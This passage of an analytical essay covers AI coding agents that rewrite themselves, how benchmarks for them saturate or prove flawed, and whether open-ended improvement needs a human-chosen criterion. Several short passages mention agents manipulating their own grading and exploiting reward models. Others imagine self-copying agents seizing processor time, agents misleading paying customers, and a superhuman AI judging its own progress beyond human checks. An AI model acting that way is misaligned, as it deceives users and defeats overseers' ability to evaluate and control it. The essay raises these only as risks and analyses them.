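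Qu and colleagues also had two stronger models try to improve the same agent, instead of having it improve itself. With the open goal, GPT-6 Astra raised the agent's scores to 70.7% on GPQA and 60.0% on AIME, and the agent's scores on the other two benchmarks fell less than when it modified itself. GPT-5.6 Sol lowered its scores on all four benchmarks. Sol stopped after 1.3 hours and Astra after seven, so the comparison reflects how long each model worked as well as its skill.

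### What steers the search now

Without a score, the search depends on the model's existing criteria for a good agent. ELITE's merging instructions call for the children with "the strongest behavioral mechanisms" but don't define strength. According to Ren and colleagues, the model uses its programming knowledge to find the agent's limitations. That knowledge acts as a hidden objective because it determines which changes the search proposes and keeps.

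The changes that SelfSearch made suggest where such knowledge comes from. Within two generations, the GPT agents had added a tool that replaces an exact passage of text and another that displays a chosen range of lines. The Darwin Gödel Machine had found both with the help of benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues point out that these tools resemble designs that earlier research had shown to work well for coding agents. Researchers had established this by testing agents on benchmarks, and models may have learned from the published results. AI companies also train models directly on programming tasks with automatic tests. So a search without scores probably still benefits from a great deal of earlier selection by score.

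This hidden objective reflects many software projects instead of a benchmark's 60 tasks, which may explain why ELITE's improvements carried over better. But the search can't detect when the model is wrong. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment without tests, GPT-5.4 revised a good scaffold until its score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The search may also run out of ideas once the agent contains most of what its model knows about building agents. Ren and colleagues say longer runs are needed to see what happens after the easily found faults are gone.

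People's taste also influences the search. Yang and colleagues refined their instructions by reading the code that trial runs produced, though they did not score the agents from those runs.

### New directions or familiar scores

So far, most of the evidence suggests that self-improvement without benchmark scores in the loop takes fewer resources but leads to familiar results. ELITE roughly matched the older systems on the benchmark they had optimised for, and SelfSearch rediscovered known tools. One exception is a tool that the GPT agents built to read records of their own editing. They refined it over several generations, but the final agents never used it in 269 benchmark tasks, so a search guided by those tasks would have been unlikely to develop it.

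However, these studies measure everything with existing benchmarks, so they would be unlikely to detect an agent's improvement in a new direction.

A simple control would show how much the loop adds to the model's knowledge. Researchers could ask the same model once, with the same budget, to write the best agent it can. If that agent did as well as the product of ten generations, the loop would mainly be retrieving what the model already knew. The closest existing comparison is a version of SelfSearch in which the starting agent did all the editing. On SWE-bench Verified, this version's agents did no better than the starting agent with the GPT models, and gained less than half as much as the full system with the DeepSeek models. This suggests that an editor that improves along the way matters, but the two versions differ by only two to four tasks out of 120.

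The same comparison would be more informative in an unfamiliar setting, where the model has little published advice to use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that revising the scaffold did help in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, scoring 80% higher than repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold, but the games gave the agents detailed feedback. Running ELITE on such games with and without that feedback would separate what the model already knows from what it learns from the scores. The freshly generated games in *SelfImprove-Bench* would also work. All versions would need the same computing budget, since *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) warns that extra model calls can raise scores even on tasks kept out of the search.

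Detecting improvement in a new direction requires a test that nobody chose beforehand. The agents in RSI-Env have to keep a journal of their hypotheses and experiments. After an open run, researchers could use the journal to write new tasks that test whatever the agent was trying to improve, then give them to the agent's first and last versions. If the last version did much better on these tasks but no better on the usual benchmarks, the agent would have improved in a direction those benchmarks miss.

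## Replacing each benchmark with a harder one made by people

When a benchmark no longer distinguishes between agents, most laboratories take the simpler approach of switching to a harder one. No single benchmark has to last if people keep writing new ones. Each search still optimizes a fixed score, but the agents and the people who write their benchmarks could together form an open-ended process.

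This proposal rests on three premises:

1. People supply new tests at least as fast as agents use up the old ones.
2. Each new test measures something that earlier ones did not.
3. The tests are sound, so a higher score means a better agent.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large fraction soon came close to saturation, leaving little room for scores to rise. Many others never came into wide use, so making many new benchmarks does not guarantee a supply of useful ones.

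### How long recent benchmarks lasted

The table shows how quickly the best scores rose on four well-known benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | about 20% | 53.5% | 4 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to software) | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
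| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9% | under 6 months |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from competitions in 2020 and 2024. The early FrontierMath score is for the original 50 problems, and the later one is for a corrected set of 43.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the aim of each game for itself, and its score for a level is the square of its efficiency compared with a strong human player (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). If the human needs 10 actions and the agent 100, the agent gets (10/100)², or 1%. Scores below 1% at the launch in March 2026 therefore don't mean that the models achieved nothing, and a moderate gain in efficiency can raise the score a lot.

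Both later ARC-AGI-3 scores are from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the lower score to a plain scaffold, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Changing the scaffold raised the score by 37 points, although no self-rewriting agent produced either scaffold.

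No successor was ready when Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize is still considering what the next generation should test, and mentions recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation as possibilities. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports a plan to release a new version each year, up to the fifth. If each lasted as long as the third, agents would saturate it about halfway through its year.

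Models still have some room to improve on coding benchmarks. In November 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presented 100 tasks written by practising engineers and selected to be hard for current models, but the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, initially scored 67.3%. The benchmark gives partial credit, so this score makes it look closer to saturation than it is. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

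A second benchmark from the same month shows how much results depend on the scoring method. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), a news report in Arabic, describes 273 tasks that researchers led by Alibaba drew from real coding sessions in which users had struggled with their AI tools. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average, but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks.

So far, people have always had a harder coding test available, but harder tests now last months instead of years.

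### Whether a successor measures anything new

In SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and ExpertCrowd-SWE, the agent has to change an existing codebase. The later benchmarks have larger tasks and more programming languages, but they are new goals of the same kind, like a bigger farm in the farming game.

A harder benchmark of the same kind may also lose some of its value before it is released, because models may already have trained on similar tasks. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, but people need about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first and about 300 in the second. A laboratory can have a model write and solve such puzzles for practice, as Absolute Zero does with programs. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the strongest models have trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it cites a test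 in which the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC code for colours, where 3 stands for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

The foundation therefore made its third benchmark a different kind of task and set up a small game studio to produce it. It tested the games for novelty. For example, if two games can each be played by a 100-line program, and a single program of 100 lines or fewer can play both, the games are probably too similar. Ten people then tried each game, and at least two had to complete it. Random play could win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

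POET admits obstacle courses by similar rules, but here people invent the games, and the difficulty depends on what people can do rather than on what the current agents can do. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them.

Changing benchmarks also interrupts the record of progress, since an agent that scores 80% on an old test and 67% on its successor has not become worse. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an updated agent with its frozen predecessor on the same held-out tasks. Researchers who did this whenever they changed benchmarks could tell whether gains on the old test carried over to the new one.

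### Whether the tests are sound

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by repairing an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and that OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI published those 500 tasks in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026.

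By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The best model was failing 19% of the benchmark, so flawed tasks may have accounted for most of the remaining room for improvement.

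One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams. The hidden tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task. A correct solution that gave the function a different name would fail.

The second problem was contamination, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Every strong model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the researchers considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a setting that the task didn't mention but that a later version of the software had introduced. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

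OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them to be broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

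If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model reached 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete solution passes, but even by the engineers' count these make up only 9.4% of the benchmark. The model probably passed others by guessing requirements that the task left out, or by remembering the original solution.

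If the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided ELITE's rivals were typical of the benchmark, about 18 of them were broken. A search that optimises for broken tasks rewards good guesses as well as good software.

Expert mathematics is not immune either. Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42% of its problems in June 2026.

Newer benchmarks take more precautions. Pigott checked that every grader gives full marks to the reference solution and none to unchanged code. Nearly half the tasks come with lazy, deliberately deceptive or alternative solutions that the grader has to classify correctly. Of the 100 tasks, 76 remain unpublished. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every public ranking come with an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaks, any unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset.

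These precautions make the third premise more plausible for future tests, but they also make the first harder to satisfy because they require time and experts. Agents can do some of the work. OpenAI points out that flaws are easier to find now that models can inspect tests, code and failed attempts in detail.

### What a harder test costs

The human work a benchmark requires depends largely on how long its tasks take people. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and an expert needs 16 hours for each. A human baseline, in which one expert attempts every task once, takes 800 hours. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. To stay equally challenging, the tasks must take 128 hours each after one year, and a baseline takes 6,400 hours. After two years, a baseline would take 51,200 hours, the equivalent of about 26 people working full-time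 for a year. Writing and checking the tasks, and having several experts attempt each one, would add more hours.

Some hard tests consist of short tasks. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people a few minutes. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. At that rate, ten human attempts at each of the benchmark's 135 games would cost about $17,000 before bonuses. Testing Astra once on 55 of the games with the plain scaffold cost $26,000.

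But this works only while some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, and Astra has made such tasks scarcer. With the better scaffold, it needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the levels. If such tasks run out, the remaining hard ones will be long or highly specialised, and the expert-hours calculation will apply to them.

Benchmark makers could also drop the human baseline, since a program can check whether software works even if nobody has timed an expert on the same task. They would still need to know that the task is possible and the check is fair, and the SWE-bench successors failed to ensure this.

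### Tests drawn from work that people do anyway

People constantly write new problems for purposes other than testing machines, and a benchmark could collect them as they appear. LiveCodeBench, for example, gathers problems from programming contests. Researchers can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the software company Snowflake, describes a benchmark built from ordinary work. It consists of 65 changes that Snowflake's engineers had already reviewed and merged into the company's code. Agents start from the earlier code and a description of the change, and they succeed if their code passes the tests that shipped with the original change. Scripts do every stage of building the benchmark except writing the descriptions, so it can be updated as the engineers work. The code is private, which makes contamination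 less likely.

New tasks are not necessarily harder. The best agent, Snowflake's own running on Claude Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts. The tasks are as difficult as the company's everyday work, so they get harder only if that work does. Snowflake also says that its engineers write more and more of their code with AI agents, so future tasks would increasingly come from changes made by agents rather than people.

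Open mathematical problems avoid this limit, because they are by definition harder than anything people have managed so far. Their answers can't have leaked, and mathematicians keep posing new ones. But the scores barely distinguish between models. GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved five of 68 such problems, after attempts that cost more than $220,000, and no other model solved any. A search that used these problems as its objective would give nearly every agent a score of zero, as an IQ test would for the bacteria in Clune's example. The problems work better as an occasional test of the strongest models.

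### Measuring agents against systems that people built

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, use a scale without a maximum, instead of counting solved tasks. An agent gets between four and 12 hours, powerful graphics processors and no internet access to build one part of what AI companies need to develop the next agent. The benchmark then compares its work with a mature human-built system on the same hardware. The table shows the results for the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold:

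| Task | Human-built system | Opus 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (prediction error, lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 1.11 |
| Prepare a model for later reinforcement learning (accuracy) | 0.175 | 0.319 | 1.82 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning (share of tasks solved) | 0.539 | 0.533 | 0.99 |
| Run a large model for many users (simulated income per processor-hour) | $8.18 | $11.52 | 1.41 |
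| Write a scaffold for a coding agent (task score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1.07 |
| Share 16 processors among 28 models (quality of service) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 1.11 |

The index is the average of the six ratios. Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Six of the eleven agents scored zero on running the large model.

The result is impressive, but some of the leads are less solid than they look in the index. The largest ratio, 1.82, came partly from training the model to finish its reasoning in time and answer in the format that the graders expected. Opus 5.5's scaffold beat Claude Code by fixing one more bug, and each such fix adds more than twice the gap between their scores. When the researchers repeated the task of running the large model with Opus 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort, it beat the human-built system at three of them, and its wins did not follow the order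 of effort.

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues argue that the benchmark still has ample room because even the best results could be much better. The ratio has no set cap, but it still has limits. The human-built system for training a coding agent already produces one that solves 53.9% of tasks, so the ratio on that task cannot exceed 1.86. Half of that score comes from SWE-bench Verified tasks, whose defects the new benchmark inherits. The other quantities also have limits, such as processor speed, though nobody knows exactly where they lie.

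The tasks are also much smaller than real AI development, as the researchers acknowledge, and they call the benchmark a proxy for the skills that recursive self-improvement requires. They had to build safeguards against agents that manipulate their own grading. Evaluating one agent takes about 350 processor-hours, so a search with 80 agents, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would take about 28,000. For now, the benchmark is more practical for measuring agents than as the objective of such a search.

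### Who is open-ended

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, whether self-improving agents are open-ended depends on what the system includes. A search tied to one benchmark eventually stops producing anything novel, but if the system also includes the people who write the next benchmark, its agents and tests may stay both novel and learnable for a long time.

If the system includes the people who make the benchmarks, though, it too easily counts as open-ended. Human science and technology were probably open-ended long before these agents existed, so a system that includes the people doing them will be open-ended whatever tools they use. Astronomers and their telescope would qualify. The useful test is to remove the people, and a search guided by scores would eventually stall without them.

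The agents influence the next benchmark. ARC Prize describes its series as a feedback loop between research questions and advances in AI. Astra's results determined when the third benchmark stopped being useful and what the fourth cannot simply repeat. But the agents' results only show which tests no longer work, and people still have to think of a better one.

For a company that wants better coding agents this year, it hardly matters whether the open-endedness comes from the agents or from the people writing the tests, as long as the next test is ready in time. It matters more as the agents get faster. A run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and ELITE takes about five hours, while ARC-AGI-3 needed a studio, hundreds of testers and repeated redesign. When a search takes hours and a sound test takes months to make, the speed of self-improvement depends mostly on how fast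 people can write tests.

People also cannot write tests for some tasks. They can set a problem they cannot solve, but only if they can recognise a solution. For example, the only reliable check that software will keep working for ten years may take ten years.

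## Whether the human choice of goal has only moved

A company that replaces its benchmark every few months is openly choosing the goal itself. The other approaches are meant to remove the human choice of goal, but each has turned out to involve a human decision somewhere. Sceptics argue that this was unavoidable.

### The regress argument

A search has to keep some of what it produces and drop the rest. If an archive started with one agent, and every agent in it had one child per round, the archive would double each round and hold about a trillion agents after 40 rounds if the program kept developing them all. So the program needs a criterion for choosing which agents to develop. It could choose at random, but then nobody would have a reason to expect the agents to improve.

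Either people supply the criterion or the system picks it from several candidates. But picking a criterion is another search, which needs its own criterion. However many levels the designers add, no higher level can pick the criterion for the top one, so the sceptic concludes that a human choice always remains.

Zhang and colleagues similarly argue in their paper on hyperagents that if a fixed meta agent limits a system, adding a second to improve the first "merely shifts the issue upward".

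Letting the meta agent rewrite itself avoids the extra levels, but this works less well for criteria. Test scores can show whether a rewritten meta agent is better than the old one, but a rewritten criterion has no such independent test. Suppose a program ranks agents by speed and is allowed to replace that criterion. If it chooses the new criterion by speed too, it will pick whichever one leads to the fastest agents, and speed remains the goal. If each candidate criterion is scored by its own standard, almost any of them can win, including one that gives every agent full marks.

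The argument shows only that the criterion has to come from outside the search, not that a person chose it or that it describes a goal.

### Who decides what

The table lists who makes the four choices that set a loop's goal. Where it names a model, agent or program, that part of the system makes the choice during the run.

| System | Tasks | Scoring | Selection rule | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
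| Darwin Gödel Machine | People | People | People | People |
| Hyperagents | People | People | People, except in a side test | People |
| Novelty search | People | People pick which differences count | People | People |
| POET | Program, within set limits | People | People | People |
| OMNI-EPIC | Language model | Language model | Language model's taste | People |
| Absolute Zero | Language model | Python interpreter | People | People |
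| DiscoRL | People | Learned loss, human rewards | People | People |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | People | Evolved evaluators, human anchor | People | People |
| Digital Red Queen | Evolved opponents | Game rules | People | People |
| ELITE | None in the search | Language model reads code | Language model, fixed checks | People |
| RSI-Env, open goal | Agent | Agent | People: accept what runs | Agent |
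| Successive benchmarks | People, repeatedly | People, repeatedly | People | People |

Machines now set the tasks in several systems, but people choose the domain in all of them except RSI-Env. Qu and colleagues designed its open goal so that the agent would formulate even the problem itself. People still supplied the starting model, the training services and the rule for accepting new versions.

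The table leaves out some human influence, because the language models in it learned their judgement from human text. It also uses the label "People" for choices as different as a list of 60 bug reports and the rules of a game that nobody has mastered.

### A criterion without a target

Natural selection has had the same criterion for billions of years: organisms persist if they leave descendants. This is not a target, because it doesn't specify what a successful organism is like. Bacteria and elephants both meet it. A thick coat that helps in a cold climate is harmful in a warm one, and an organism's surroundings keep changing, partly because other organisms evolve too.

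*Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) describes most evolutionary algorithms as an inversion of natural evolution. In nature, an organism counts as fit because its traits allowed it to reproduce, so its fitness is apparent only afterwards. In the algorithms, researchers decide beforehand which traits count as fit, and solutions with those traits get to reproduce.

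*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) cites the view that organisms create mechanisms, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended.

Natural selection's criterion comes from outside and nobody chose it, so natural selection refutes the last step of the regress argument. It is hard to copy, though, because anyone who simulates evolution has to build the world in which the organisms compete. The researchers in the predator-prey study expected open-ended evolution to depend on an explicit behavioural condition for reproduction, which they had to write themselves.

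Survival does not make an agent useful either. Suppose self-rewriting agents shared a data centre, and each could copy itself whenever it obtained enough processor time. Even if nobody set them a goal, selection would favour agents that took processor time from the others. It would favour writing good software only if that helped agents get more processor time. Most people who build coding agents would consider this a dangerous failure.

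### How much the choice specifies

A pass mark copies one feature of natural selection, the requirement that individuals meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce. Hughes and colleagues summarise this as one of four conditions for open-ended evolution that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014, and it is the only one that resembles a score. The other three are that the individuals' evolution must create new ways of meeting the criterion, that they must decide for themselves how to interact with their world, and that their possible complexity must have no built-in limit.

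A rough calculation shows how much less a pass mark constrains a search than a rule that keeps only the top scorers. Suppose a search produces 1,000 agents per round. Keeping the top ten selects one agent in 100, which conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about what the designers want. A pass mark that half the agents meet conveys at most one bit. Over 20 rounds, the totals are at most about 133 bits and 20 bits.

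But a weak criterion lets the search drift if mutations are random, and leaves the direction to the model's training if a language model proposes the changes. ELITE's merging step, for example, discards surprisingly little. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the merged agents used the main idea of 25 of the 41 eligible proposals. Most of the steering therefore probably happened earlier, when the model generated the proposals.

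Defenders of open-endedness can accept that humans always make some choice of goal and reply that how much the choice determines matters more than whether it exists. Someone who picks 60 bug reports determines nearly everything a search can get credit for, while someone who asks for useful software determines very little of it. I find this the most persuasive reply, but it has a weakness.

A search can't use a vague goal until somebody turns it into something checkable, which makes the goal specific again. "Useful software" has to become a test suite, a panel of graders or a customer's payment, and each would favour different agents.

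### Human relevance as a requirement

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in a way that allows different observers, but they treat humans as the most important because the aim is to produce things that people value. They warn that without guidance, an open-ended system in a field as broad as mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems. On this view, the process is worth running partly because it is tied to human interests.

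This reply defends the human criterion without showing that a system could do without one. The definition allows any observer, so a system must be relevant to humans to be useful, but not to be open-ended. The observer also can't intervene in the system, so it serves as a measure rather than an objective. For the observer's judgement to influence the search, something inside the system must stand in for it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a "proxy observer", which could be a language model. Somebody has to build that proxy, and it may be wrong.

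### When a closed system can keep improving

Tom Schaul, who also worked on that definition, examines this gap between observer and proxy. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a closed system, which takes in nothing from outside once it is running. An agent inside learns partly from its own output, while an observer outside measures its performance. He argues that the agent can master any ability the observer wants if three conditions hold:

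- *Feedback.* The signals inside the system must contain enough information to learn from, and must stay in line with the observer's judgement.
- *Coverage.* The agent must keep generating experience broad enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't guarantee this, because an agent may never try the behaviour that the feedback would rank highest.
- *Capacity.* The system needs enough computing power and memory. Schaul expects both to keep growing and mostly sets this condition aside.

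Schaul's example is a system for mathematics with a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. The agent can also formulate its own lemmas and store them for later proofs. The observer only wants to know whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. People specify very little here, but the agent could improve for a long time before it proved the hypothesis. Schaul concedes that the example avoids most of the feedback problem, since a program can check proofs.

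The regress argument applies to feedback. An agent that learns from rewards can correct its behaviour, but nothing in a closed system corrects the rewards. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a score and the ability it stands for can diverge even if no agent cheats. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with a time limit, but its users care only whether an agent solves a task, not how quickly. The first agent solves eight tasks, four of them in time. A rewrite solves seven, five in time, and the next rewrite solves six, all in time. The measured score rises from 4 to 6 while the true score falls from 8 to 6. The paper recommends occasionally retesting with a longer limit. That would reveal this loss, but only because somebody already knew that the time limit was the problem.

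Some approaches to open-endedness are weak in task coverage and others in feedback. A fixed benchmark gives fairly reliable feedback but covers too few tasks. Novelty search aims for wider coverage, but its feedback has no connection to what an observer might want. Absolute Zero's interpreter gives dependable feedback, but the puzzles tend to become less varied and all of them are programs. DiscoRL covers many games but no problems without a numerical reward.

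Interestingness models and evolved evaluators make feedback less reliable because they are learned substitutes for human judgement. Schaul notes that a reward model trained on stored human preferences makes a system self-contained, but agents can exploit it, and it is unreliable on unfamiliar material. Anchoring to human labels slows the drift from human judgement but doesn't stop it. Loops without scores may be the most vulnerable, since one model both proposes and judges, and a blind spot in one role is likely to affect the other. Agents with a frozen model are also limited in capacity, because extra computing power doesn't change the model's weights.

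*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) is less optimistic than Schaul. It argues that closed loops settle into states where more rounds bring little improvement, and that escaping them requires outside input. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "closed". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses it for loops whose training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent check on correctness. By that definition, neither self-play in Go nor Schaul's mathematical system is closed, because the rules of Go determine who won and the mathematical system has a proof checker. Both are closed in Schaul's sense, since nothing enters while they run. A loop may therefore need no new input if its designers have built in an independent check.

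For areas without a proof checker, Schaul proposes many narrow sources of feedback instead of one general source. Each source is a language game, a set of rules for an exchange in words, such as a debate or negotiation, that ends with a score for each player. A fair score is easier to design for one game than for general ability. A "meta-critic" then only has to judge which games are good for the agent, and can do so after the agent has played them.

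Judging games is easier than judging every answer, but the meta-critic still needs a criterion for good games. Schaul also considers an agent that invents its games and chooses which to play. He acknowledges that this larger game has no well-defined feedback, and that nobody knows whether a substitute such as learning progress would be enough.

### A loop steered by paying customers

Suppose self-rewriting agents sold software on an open market. Each agent pays for its own computing. One that earns more than it spends can pay for a rewritten copy of itself, and one that runs out of money stops. Nobody sets the tasks, the scoring or the type of software. Agents must stay solvent, much as organisms must survive and reproduce, and both criteria stay constant and specify little about how to meet them. An agent that writes tax programs and one that writes games could both persist, and customers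 might come to want things that nobody had thought of when the process started.

Humans still make choices in this loop, but those choices are spread over many people, who choose after seeing the products. Every sale also brings in new information, so the loop isn't closed.

It would still weaken feedback, since customers can pay only for qualities they notice. A program with a hidden security flaw sells as well as a sound one until somebody exploits it, and an agent might earn more by misleading its customers than by serving them. People who can't pay have no influence, and neither do people harmed by software that others bought.

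Coverage would also fall. An agent that spent ten years on an invention with no immediate buyers would go bankrupt, so the loop would lose many stepping stones. Somebody could subsidise such agents, but would then need a criterion for choosing which ones.

### Discoveries that nobody can recognise

Suppose a loop makes discoveries whose value no human can ever recognise. These differ from discoveries that people merely can't understand, since patients can tell that a drug has cured them without knowing how it works, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician can follow. They also differ from discoveries whose value people recognise only later, as with the ellipse, which Greek geometers studied some 1,800 years before Kepler found that planets move along one.

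In the imagined case, people could never distinguish the loop's output from that of a program that changes itself at random, so the loop would not be open-ended for humans. But Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI could have a better memory than people and might judge itself open-ended long after people no longer could.

Such an AI would be the only judge of its own progress. Its judgement might be correct, but people would have no evidence of that and no reason to keep paying to run the AI.

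### The strong claim and the weak claim

The stronger of the two claims is that a system can keep improving with no external criterion. The regress argument defeats it, because without a criterion no change counts as an improvement, and a criterion judged only by itself provides no evidence of improvement.

The weak claim is that a system can keep improving without a fixed target. The system's criterion for improvement may leave open what success will look like, or may change along with the system. Natural selection fits this description, and the regress argument doesn't count against the weak claim.

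A useful test of the weak claim is whether a loop can reverse its ranking of the same two agents without human intervention. A search that ranks agents by their scores on a fixed benchmark can't, except through noise. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can when a new evaluator takes over, and POET can when a new obstacle course favours a gait that was useless on the old ones. Passing the test is not enough, however, because a criterion that changed at random would also reverse rankings.

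Existing labels don't separate the two claims well. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, cites a taxonomy that calls self-improvement bounded if each update is evaluated against fixed external criteria, and open-ended if the system can also modify the mechanisms that govern improvement. Hyperagents fit both descriptions, because they rewrite their own improvement procedure while their results are still measured by fixed tasks and scores. The taxonomy sensibly treats human involvement separately, since a loop can run unsupervised and still pursue a target that people set in advance.

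The weak claim also leaves room for people to steer. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sceptics argue that self-training without an external signal degrades, and that current systems cannot choose good problems. But according to the survey, none of the sceptics' formal results limits what self-improvement could achieve under human direction, and self-improvement of this kind is a fair description of what leading AI companies already do.

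A criterion that can change may become one that people don't want. Schaul takes Athens' execution of Socrates for corrupting the young as a hint that learning through dialogue may not stay in line with what outsiders intend. He expects that anyone who builds a superhuman AI will keep checking it and adjusting its training. If the agent learned by playing many small games, its designers could see which ones it was playing and how quickly it was learning from each, and change the mix.
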